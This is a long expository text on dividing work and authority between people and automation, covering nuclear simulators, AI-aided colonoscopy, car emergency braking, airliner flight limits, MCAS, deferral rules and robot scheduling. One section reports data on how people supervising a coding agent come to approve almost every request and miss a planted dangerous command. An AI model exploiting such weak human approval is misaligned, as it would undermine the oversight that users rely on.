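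In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four studies that their colleagues had run in nuclear power plant simulators between 1998 and 2009. In the most recent study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with faults. An expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have dropped out of the loop, and the researchers searched performance records, videos and interviews for further signs. They found 17 probable cases, but on closer examination they did not find the expected loss of performance.

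The 1998 study ran into trouble earlier, when the researchers tried to check how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, using records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing what they counted.

The remaining two studies, both from 2002, compared degrees of automation in the software that guides operators through written procedures. In one, at a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

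The other study used licensed crews. It became the centre of the dispute when Jamieson and Skraaning published its results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews each worked at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual procedures. In every scenario, the crew had to deal with a pressure-relief valve that stuck open. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted effects on workload and handling the failure did not appear.

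### What could explain the disagreement

The two sides may have studied different failures. In the pooled experiments, the automation broke down and people had to do its work, whereas in the control room, a valve broke while the procedure software kept running. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, argue that there is no reason to expect working fault-management software to make people worse at managing faults, and that it might make them better. This is a strong objection, but the two kinds of failure overlap, because the automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve and the crew had to step in where it stopped.

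Wickens and colleagues also doubt that the study measured situation awareness. Operators reported how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. With eight crews, it could easily have missed a real difference in how they handled the failure. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

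Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to address the complaint that they had too little data, and again found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. They have never given much weight to the operators' own reports, which could reflect dislike of unfamiliar software.

The participants also differed. A student in a laboratory knows the task only from a short training session and usually does it alone. Licensed operators know the plant from years of work, and in a crew one person can follow the plant while another follows the software. The crews also met a stuck valve in scenario after scenario, so they had reason to expect another. Outside the simulator, the dangerous failure is often the first, after months of normal operation.

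The gain in routine performance is the best-supported finding in this dispute. The penalty after a failure is well supported for people doing simple tasks with little training, but nobody has a good estimate of its size for professional crews. The control-room studies give some reason to think that expertise and teamwork reduce it, but they do not show that a crew would cope if the automation it relied on failed without warning.

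### Losing the skill itself

Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show whether skills fade over months or years. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. The doctors then did some examinations with the system and some without it.

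The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

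The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have contributed to the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so they may have been more tired or more rushed.

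Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a marker to appear, and searched less actively when there was none. That habit could disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to show which had happened. Hospitals that want to prevent either could reserve some examinations for unaided work.

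### Watching an AI agent work

A developer who supervises a coding agent works much like Bainbridge's operator, but the software records almost every decision the developer makes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used these records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

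New users of an AI agent let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work that the agent does before it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

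In older terms, these users were moving from management by consent towards management by exception. They may still have been paying attention. A developer who watches the agent and steps in when it takes a wrong turn may be supervising it better than one who clicks "approve" forty times. But once approval requests are off, interrupting is the only way to stop a bad action, so interruptions would probably rise even if attention stayed the same. Anthropic also notes that some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users configuring the product to their preferences. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it.

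The agent also starts some of these exchanges. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, which AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* highlights as surprising. These questions are a form of escalation, so users cannot count on them when the agent is confidently wrong.

The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports later figures from Anthropic, in which users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed for longer work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click through many requests stop looking closely at them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions so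 that a separate program, rather than the user, checks individual commands.

An approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If 97% of the commands were harmless, an attentive user would have approved 97% of them. The high rejection rate for plans is ambiguous too, because a developer may turn down a safe plan after thinking of a better one. The same post cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on particular lines fell by 22% as people used the agents for longer. Either careless reviewing or better agents could explain those changes.

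When a supervisor approves a sound request, the approval doesn't show whether they checked it, so researchers have to plant a mistake to find out. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one routine request in the middle of a session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after more than fifty requests. Those who approved the command may not have read it, or they may have read it and trusted the agent anyway. The latter would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

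The decline over a session is roughly what Bainbridge would have predicted, and the test is closer than any approval rate to blanking the screens in a simulator study. But fatigue cannot explain why about five in six testers let the command through even at the start of a session. The testers worked in an isolated environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers working on their own projects might catch more.

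## When should a machine be able to overrule its operator?

Designers can let a machine respond to a danger that its human supervisor misses. Many cars already brake for a driver who hasn't noticed that the traffic ahead is stopping. Such a car overrides its driver by replacing the driver's action, or lack of action, with its own. For a second or two, this breaks Billings's principle that the human operator must be in command.

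Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine may sometimes need to overrule its operator for safety. They analyse cases where a driver fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or does something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. People ignore some warnings and need time to understand the rest, so Inagaki and Sheridan think the case for letting the car's computer act would be almost obvious if it were always right. They therefore assume that it makes mistakes.

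### The driver who does not brake

The computer first judges whether the traffic ahead is dangerous. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking. It steps in only when it finds danger and no braking, and then it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. The analysis uses these symbols:

- **U** means that the situation really is unsafe, and **S** that it is safe.
- **NA** means that the driver really is taking no action, and **A** that the driver is acting.
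- Quotation marks show what the computer judges, so **"U"** means that the computer considers the situation unsafe, rightly or wrongly.
- **P("U"|U)** is the probability that the computer recognises a danger when there is one.
- **P("NA"|NA)** is the probability that it recognises that the driver is doing nothing when that is true.
- **P(IA|warning)** is the probability that the driver initiates the necessary action (IA) after a warning, and does so in time.

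When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the probability of preventing a crash is:

with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Multiplying the terms assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently. That is plausible if one is based on radar and the other on the brake pedal. The second formula also assumes that braking is enough to avoid the crash.

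Suppose the computer detects 98% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. The warning prevents a crash with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.68. Automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97.

In this comparison, automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning, because the formulas differ only in the probability that the driver responds to the warning, which is never more than 1. Any argument against automatic braking must therefore depend on what happens when the computer is wrong.

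The car may fail to notice that the driver is already braking. This error does little harm, since the car only brakes somewhat harder than the driver expected, and it should be rare because a car can easily detect when the driver is pressing the pedal. The more serious error, with probability P("U"|S), is to detect a danger that isn't there. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to ignore the next one, while needless braking may cause the car behind to hit this one.

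The computer can make fewer such errors by waiting for more evidence. As Inagaki and Sheridan point out, waiting works better for a system that brakes than for one that warns, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react. A car can also do both, warning early and braking late.

### How many false alarms is a crash worth?

Inagaki and Sheridan do not estimate the harm done by false alarms, which would also require knowing how rare real dangers are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that for every 10,000 safe episodes of driving there is one in which a danger arises and the driver does nothing about it, and that the computer wrongly detects a danger in one safe episode in a thousand, so that P("U"|S) is 0.001.

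In the 10,000 safe episodes, the car brakes needlessly about 10 times (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 9.9). In the one dangerous episode, it prevents a crash with probability 0.97. That is about 10 false interventions for each crash prevented, so a driver who feels the brakes come on will usually find nothing in the road, even though the computer classifies 99.9% of safe episodes correctly.

A system that only warned would raise just as many false alarms but would prevent 0.68 of a crash on average. Braking prevents 0.29 more, and in exchange it turns 9.9 false warnings into 9.9 false brakings. Let C be the harm done by a crash and h the extra harm of a false braking over a false warning. Braking is the better choice if:

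0.29 × C > 9.9 × h

which means that a crash must be more than about 34 times as harmful as the extra harm of a false braking.

If the only harm from false braking is that another car sometimes runs into the back, that threshold means automatic braking does more good than harm as long as fewer than one in 34 false brakings causes a crash as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. A car on an empty road would easily meet this condition, but it is less certain that a car in dense motorway traffic would.

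The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If drivers responded to 95% of warnings instead of 70%, braking for them would add little, and the threshold would rise from 34 to about 204. If the computer made a tenth as many false alarms, the threshold would fall from 34 to 3.4. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would lower it only to about 33. An engineer who wants to justify automatic braking should therefore reduce false alarms first.

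### The driver who changes lanes

In the lane-change case, the computer first has to infer that the driver is about to change lanes, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then judge whether the next lane is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan consider three responses. The car can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder to turn it (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while and allow no override (hard protection).

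Hard protection prevents a crash with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U), because the computer only has to detect the lane change and the danger. Warnings and soft protection also depend on the driver breaking off the manoeuvre (BO), so their probabilities include a further factor, P(BO|warning) or P(BO|soft protection).

| Response | If a faster car really is coming | If the lane is clear |
|---|---|---|
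| Warning | The driver avoids a crash by heeding it | The driver hears a needless alarm and can change lanes |
| Soft protection | The driver avoids a crash by giving way to the stiff wheel | The driver pushes harder and changes lanes |
| Hard protection | The car prevents the crash | The driver cannot change lanes |

For a given computer, the probability of a false alarm is the same in all three rows, but the consequences get worse as the machine gains authority.

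False alarms are also harder to avoid here than in the braking case. A glance in a mirror is weaker evidence than a foot on a pedal, and drivers disagree about how large a gap is safe, so no single setting will suit all of them. A driver may also be leaving the lane to avoid something the computer has not detected, and then hard protection could cause the crash. Some errors are harmless, however. If the computer wrongly predicts a lane change and stiffens the wheel without sounding an alert, a driver who is not turning the wheel will not notice.

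Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier compared these responses in a driving simulator. Some crashes occurred because drivers disregarded the warnings. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the driver take authority back, as soft protection does, which they say might also help when a car brakes for no reason.

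The drivers who disliked hard protection would have been safer with it in that simulator. But their reluctance was reasonable, because a driver on a real road cannot know that the computer is right.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

In some Airbus and Boeing airliners, computers relay the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, its software blocks any command that would stall the aircraft, bank it beyond 67 degrees or load the structure beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. Boeing's 777 and 787 use soft limits. The controls become heavier as the pilot nears the edge of safe flight, but a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough can go past it.

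Hard limits let a pilot react quickly without having to be precise. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, and the computers will keep the wings just short of a stall, while a Boeing pilot has to judge how far to pull back without stalling.

Supporters of soft limits reply that a pilot may have a good reason to exceed a limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, an older type without computer-enforced limits, lost power in one engine and fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, far beyond the aircraft's design limit, and landed the damaged plane with everyone alive. A hard limit might have made the recovery too slow, though a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

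Airbus's limits have an advantage over hard protection in a car because they rely on direct measurements of the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle to the airflow, not on guesses about what the pilot intends or what other traffic will do. But in November 2014, two of the three airflow sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position as it climbed away from Bilbao. The computers used the readings from the two that agreed, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed its nose down. It lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. They later regained normal control by switching off one of the units that process air data. Pilots can therefore override even a hard limit, but only if they know which equipment to switch off.

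If the computers detect that their data are unreliable, they remove some of the limits on the pilots. This happened on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus whose crew lost their airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The software switched to a mode without the usual stall protection, which gave the pilots the authority to stall the aircraft when they were least able to avoid it.

Accident records can't easily settle which philosophy is better, because fatal accidents are rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

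### The jet that takes over from its pilot

The case for letting a machine act is strongest when the pilot is unconscious, because no warning can then have any effect. In 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 fighter at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, could only shout at him over the radio to recover. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself with less than four seconds left.

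The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can take control of a jet to keep it from hitting the ground. It continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, it begins the recovery the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It prompts the pilot first, flies the recovery if the pilot does nothing, and then hands control back.

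The collision avoidance system can track the jet's path and the height of the ground, but it can't directly detect whether the pilot is conscious, so it waits until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots helped find that moment by flying towards terrain and pulling up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Engineers then calculated the "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots would no longer find an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last point at which the jet could still clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval. Inagaki and Sheridan considered the same kind of late intervention for braking in cars.

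The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a fighter pilot who finds the system a nuisance can switch it off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms was the main reason they trusted it.

Pilots thus hold change authority over the system, but their control authority during a recovery was harder to settle. The test team at first let the pilot override the autopilot at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say. The team then found that an override of only 0.3 seconds could make the jet lose "hundreds of feet" of altitude, according to Mark Skoog, an engineer quoted in a safety catalogue kept by the Dutch research centre NLR. In the final design, the pilot cannot roll or yaw the jet during a recovery but can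 still pull up harder. The pilot can also cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. These controls let an alert pilot cancel at once and make it unlikely that a dazed pilot will do so by accident.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives a newer count of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm. The company helped develop the system and is selling it to Israel, so it benefits from a high number. Still, cockpit recordings make such rescues easier to confirm than most claims of averted accidents.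 The US Navy also plans to install the system on two types of jet, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

Lyons and colleagues raise the possibility that pilots take more risks because they expect the system to save them, which a count of rescues wouldn't show. They also note that a display meant to show pilots when the system is about to act could help them fly closer to the ground.

### Two orders at once

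Airliners carry a different device to keep them from hitting each other. It measures the height and distance of nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the device, the two devices coordinate their instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. At the time of the accident described here, the device could not move the controls, so avoiding a collision depended on the pilots' response.

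On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on board the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his order, while the 757's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

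The crews lacked a clear rule about whether the controller's order or the device's took priority. German investigators found that the international rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory. An override switch would not have helped, because both crews had full control of their aircraft throughout. The devices had accurate data on the two aircraft but not the controller's order, and the controller could not see the devices' orders.

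Either order would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same source. If the 757 had stayed level at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about a thousand feet below it. The formula for warnings doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that a driver who heeds a correct warning becomes safer. At Überlingen, the 757's crew followed a correct warning, and that helped cause the collision.

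In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow their collision-avoidance device even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. This gives a machine's order precedence over a person's for good reason. The devices have more recent information than the controller and coordinate with each other, while a controller's order reaches only the crew that hears it. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself, although the pilots can disconnect it.

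### Software that acted again and again

The calculation about false braking assumes that each false detection is independent of the others. But a broken sensor can give the same wrong reading every time the computer checks it. This happened on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The aircraft had software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, the sensor in use read far too high from the start. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with a switch on the control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the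 controls to the first officer, who could not keep the aircraft level.

In principle, the crew had the authority to override MCAS, since they could counter each movement or use two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor it used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew did not know it existed. Pulling back on the column interrupted other automatic adjustments of the tail, but not this one. Boeing's safety analysis had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

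The same aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and landed safely, so recovery was possible but not reliable. The crew in Ethiopia also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

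An average false-detection rate would have hidden this danger, because MCAS might go wrong on only one flight in many thousands but would do so repeatedly on that flight. Since Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and stops working if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the tail too far for the pilots to hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

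### Rules for emergency braking

Regulators have largely accepted that a car should brake for an inattentive driver. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024. Under the UN technical standard for these systems, the driver must be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. The machine may therefore act first, but the driver can take back control, as Inagaki and Sheridan proposed.

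In the United States, carmakers began with a voluntary pledge in 2016, when twenty of them agreed to fit automatic brakes to at least 95% of their new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. They have now done so, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The pledge set a low standard, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour.

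The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a much stricter federal standard. It requires all new light vehicles to have a warning system and automatic braking that respond to both vehicles and pedestrians. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The automatic brakes must activate at speeds up to 90 miles per hour.

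Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule, but the rule's future has been in doubt. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described carmakers as being in limbo after a lawsuit and a regulatory freeze. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed extending the deadline to September 2031. The proposal is still open to public comment and the 2029 deadline stands for now, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final.

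The agency's reason for the delay is that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it puts road users at further risk. The group also found it odd that the same government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

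NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, the quantity that mattered most in the worked example. Complaints are a poor substitute. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes an investigation into about 250,000 Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way. Nobody knows how many other drivers had the same experience and didn't report it. The agency's 2023 proposal included two tests in which a car should not brake, according to JD Supra's *NHTSA Issues Proposed Rulemaking*. Such tests can help, but two staged situations can't cover everything a car might mistake for an obstacle.

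The stricter standard may make false braking more likely. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour needs far more room to stop than one at 25, so its computer has to decide whether to brake while the obstacle is further away and the evidence is weaker. Unlike the F-16's system, it can't wait until the last moment. A needless stop is also more dangerous at motorway speed than in a car park. These are good reasons to measure false braking before the rule takes effect, but a two-year delay would also allow crashes that the better brakes would have prevented.

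## Who should decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine?

An emergency brake takes over one task for a second or two, but most divisions of work between people and machines last longer, and somebody has to choose them. Suppose a bank's program scores every loan application, but a clerk has time to read only 20 files a day. The manager could set a rule in advance, perhaps that the clerk reads every application above a certain sum. The clerk could choose the files each morning, or the program could settle the cases it scores with confidence and pass on the rest. The clerk does the same amount of work in each case, but the choice of files changes which mistakes the bank makes.

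Someone therefore needs to be responsible for choosing which files go to the clerk, just as someone is responsible for each loan decision. The clerk's final say covers only the files that reach the desk.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Designers often settle the division of work in advance. An autopilot, for example, does the same job whenever it is on, however busy the pilot is. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), calls this static automation. With adaptable automation, the person can change the division during the work, for example by handing over navigation before a difficult landing. With adaptive automation, the machine has the authority to change the division by itself.

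An adaptive system needs a trigger, which may be an event, such as an engine failure, or a drop in the person's performance. The trigger may also be a sign that the person is overloaded, based on their heart rate, brain activity or eye movements.

Adaptable automation leaves the person in charge of dividing the tasks, but this adds a decision, often when they are busiest. Vogl and colleagues warn that this can intrude on pilots who already have too much to do. Adaptive automation reassigns tasks automatically, which spares the person the decision but may surprise them, making a failed handover more likely.

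Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared a changing division of work with a fixed one or with manual work. The changing systems reduced people's reported workload by about 0.5 standard deviations, so the typical person using one would report a lighter load than about 69% of people in the comparison groups. People also performed tasks better, by about 0.35 standard deviations, and handled failures better, by about 0.30, though the studies mostly measured safety indirectly, through awareness of the situation or responses to simulated faults.

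These results favour changing the division of work, but they do not show who should change it, because Johnson pooled systems that switched by themselves with systems that people switched. In some experiments that Johnson cites, people under high stress who controlled the switching worked more actively and felt more confident than people whose machine controlled it. Machines that stepped in after performance dropped sometimes left people more tired and anxious, perhaps because the takeover felt like a reprimand. Across the pooled studies, switching triggered by the person's state brought the largest gains, and switching triggered by performance brought the smallest.

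The Army reviewers, Vogl and colleagues, had much less evidence. Their search returned 2,555 articles, but only 13 applied adaptive automation in aviation, and those 13 were too different to compare directly. The reviewers used their own judgement to draw ten recommendations from them. They favour automation that adjusts to the pilot's measured state, provided the pilot can still intervene and regularly flies by hand.

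Johnson also recommends sharing the decision. The machine can change the division of tasks and let the person quickly reverse it, or it can offer to step in and wait for an answer. The HAVEit cars similarly proposed mode changes to the driver. This advice is sensible, but it relies more on the reviewers' judgement than on experiments that varied only who did the switching.

### A rule for passing on cases

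Machine-learning researchers have a more exact way to divide work that comes in separate cases, such as loan files or medical scans. They call it learning to defer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, describe it as learning when a model should make a prediction and when it should pass the decision to a human expert. The underlying rule is to give each case to whichever party has the lower expected error on it. For a case x, the AI should defer if:

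expected error of the person on x < expected error of the AI on x

The rule compares the person and the AI on each case, so a person who is worse on average may still be the better choice for some cases. In an invented example, an AI judges 100 cases. It is right on 90% of the 80 cases it is sure of and on 55% of the 20 it is unsure of. A person is right on 75% of each kind.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected number right |
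|---|---|---|
| The AI does everything | (80 × 0.90) + (20 × 0.55) | 83 |
| The AI passes on its 20 unsure cases | (80 × 0.90) + (20 × 0.75) | 87 |
| The person keeps 20 cases at random and gives the AI the rest | (20 × 0.75) + (80 × 0.83) | 81.4 |

The person is worse than the AI overall but raises the total by four in the second arrangement, because the AI gets only 55% of those 20 cases right, which is close to guessing. Anyone who did better than that on those cases would help. In the third arrangement, the same person lowers the total because they keep mostly cases the AI would have handled well.

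An AI that passed on 20 cases at random would also end up with 81.4. The gain comes from knowing who is better at which cases, and a person could in principle know that too. But knowing one's own strengths is not quite enough. If the person kept 20 cases they were certain to get right, the total would reach only 86.4, unless those cases included more than the usual share of the ones that are hard for the AI.

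The example depends on three optimistic assumptions. The first is that the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The second is that the person is as accurate on the AI's hard cases as on the rest. If those cases are blurred scans that are hard for both, and the person gets only half of them right, passing them on brings the total down to 82. The third is that the person's time is free. A bank that paid for the clerk's hours would add that cost to the left side of the rule, and the program would pass on fewer cases.

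### People who misjudge what they know

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people or an AI would be better at assigning the work. The task was to identify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. The AI, a Google image classifier, got 77.0% right by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 449 online workers to three groups and paid them for each correct answer.

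The first group worked alone and got 71.7% right. Each person in the second group could label a photograph or press a button to delegate it to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy, and they were paid for its correct answers as well as their own. They reached 74.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. They would have earned more by delegating all 100 photographs.

In the third arrangement, the AI delegated to the person. It scored how likely its best answer was to be right and handed the photograph to the person if the score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This simplifies the deferral rule by using one average for the person instead of an estimate for each photograph. The joint accuracy was 87.0%. Always using the right answer when either the AI or the person had one would have given 89.9%. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone,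 so the AI gained even from people who were not very good at the task.

A second experiment, with 453 people, examined whether people delegated badly because they were reluctant to use the AI, lacked a good strategy, or misjudged which photographs they could identify. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4.

- People without any advice delegated 13.1% of the photographs, and 74.8% of the final answers were right.
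- People advised to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4 delegated 34.2%, and 76.7% were right.
- For a third group, the computer applied that strategy automatically. It delegated 33.5%, and 77.5% were right.

People who learned the strategy mostly followed it, so reluctance to delegate is an unlikely explanation. But even when the strategy was enforced, people only matched the AI working alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, an accurate sense of what they knew. People's certainty rose and fell with the real difficulty of the easier photographs, but it was almost unrelated to difficulty for photographs that fewer than 70% of people could identify. As a result, they kept many photographs that they got wrong instead of passing them to the AI.

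The participants had some awareness of their limits. In the group without advice, people got 43% of their least certain answers right and 87% of their most certain ones. This self-knowledge was useful on average but failed on the photographs where delegation could have helped most. In a later experiment, telling people the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph made no difference to how much they delegated or how well they did.

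The AI also kept its advantage when the researchers lowered the resolution of the photographs, which reduced its accuracy to 54% and people's to 48%. Passing on the AI's least certain photographs still raised its result by about nine percentage points.

However, nobody in these experiments actually received tasks from an AI. In the third arrangement, people labelled all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used. A person who received only the hard photographs might tire sooner or get discouraged, or might try harder after learning that the AI was stuck. Fügener and colleagues expect such work to be more interesting, with the AI handling the routine tasks like an assistant, but they accept that people lose some control.

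The researchers, not the AI, wrote the rule and set the threshold. A bank could divide the job the same way, with the manager setting the threshold and the program applying it. The manager would also need to send the clerk a few randomly chosen high-confidence decisions to check, because otherwise nobody would find out how often those decisions were wrong.

### Letting a robot draw up the schedule

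Dividing a team's work is harder than dividing up photographs to identify, because one worker's delay holds up another. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) studied who should allocate such work, using a small imitation of a factory. Each of 24 participants built a Lego model with a wheeled robot and an experimenter who acted as a human assistant. The team had to fetch and then build eight parts. The robot could fetch but not build, only two workers could fetch at once, and the team had to finish each part within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

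Every participant tried three ways of allocating the work. In all three, the robot's scheduling software chose the order of the tasks.

| Who allocated the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

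The robot's allocation saved nearly six minutes in total compared with the participant's, but almost five of those minutes came from faster planning. The robot's plans were only about 11% quicker to carry out. A factory that made one plan and used it all week would save the planning time only once, so its average saving per run would be much smaller.

In Gombolay and colleagues' study, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks, and least willing if they had to allocate them themselves. The researchers had expected them to like sharing the decision best. One participant said that planning for three workers was a headache. Another found "something soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers. Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let a person override it.

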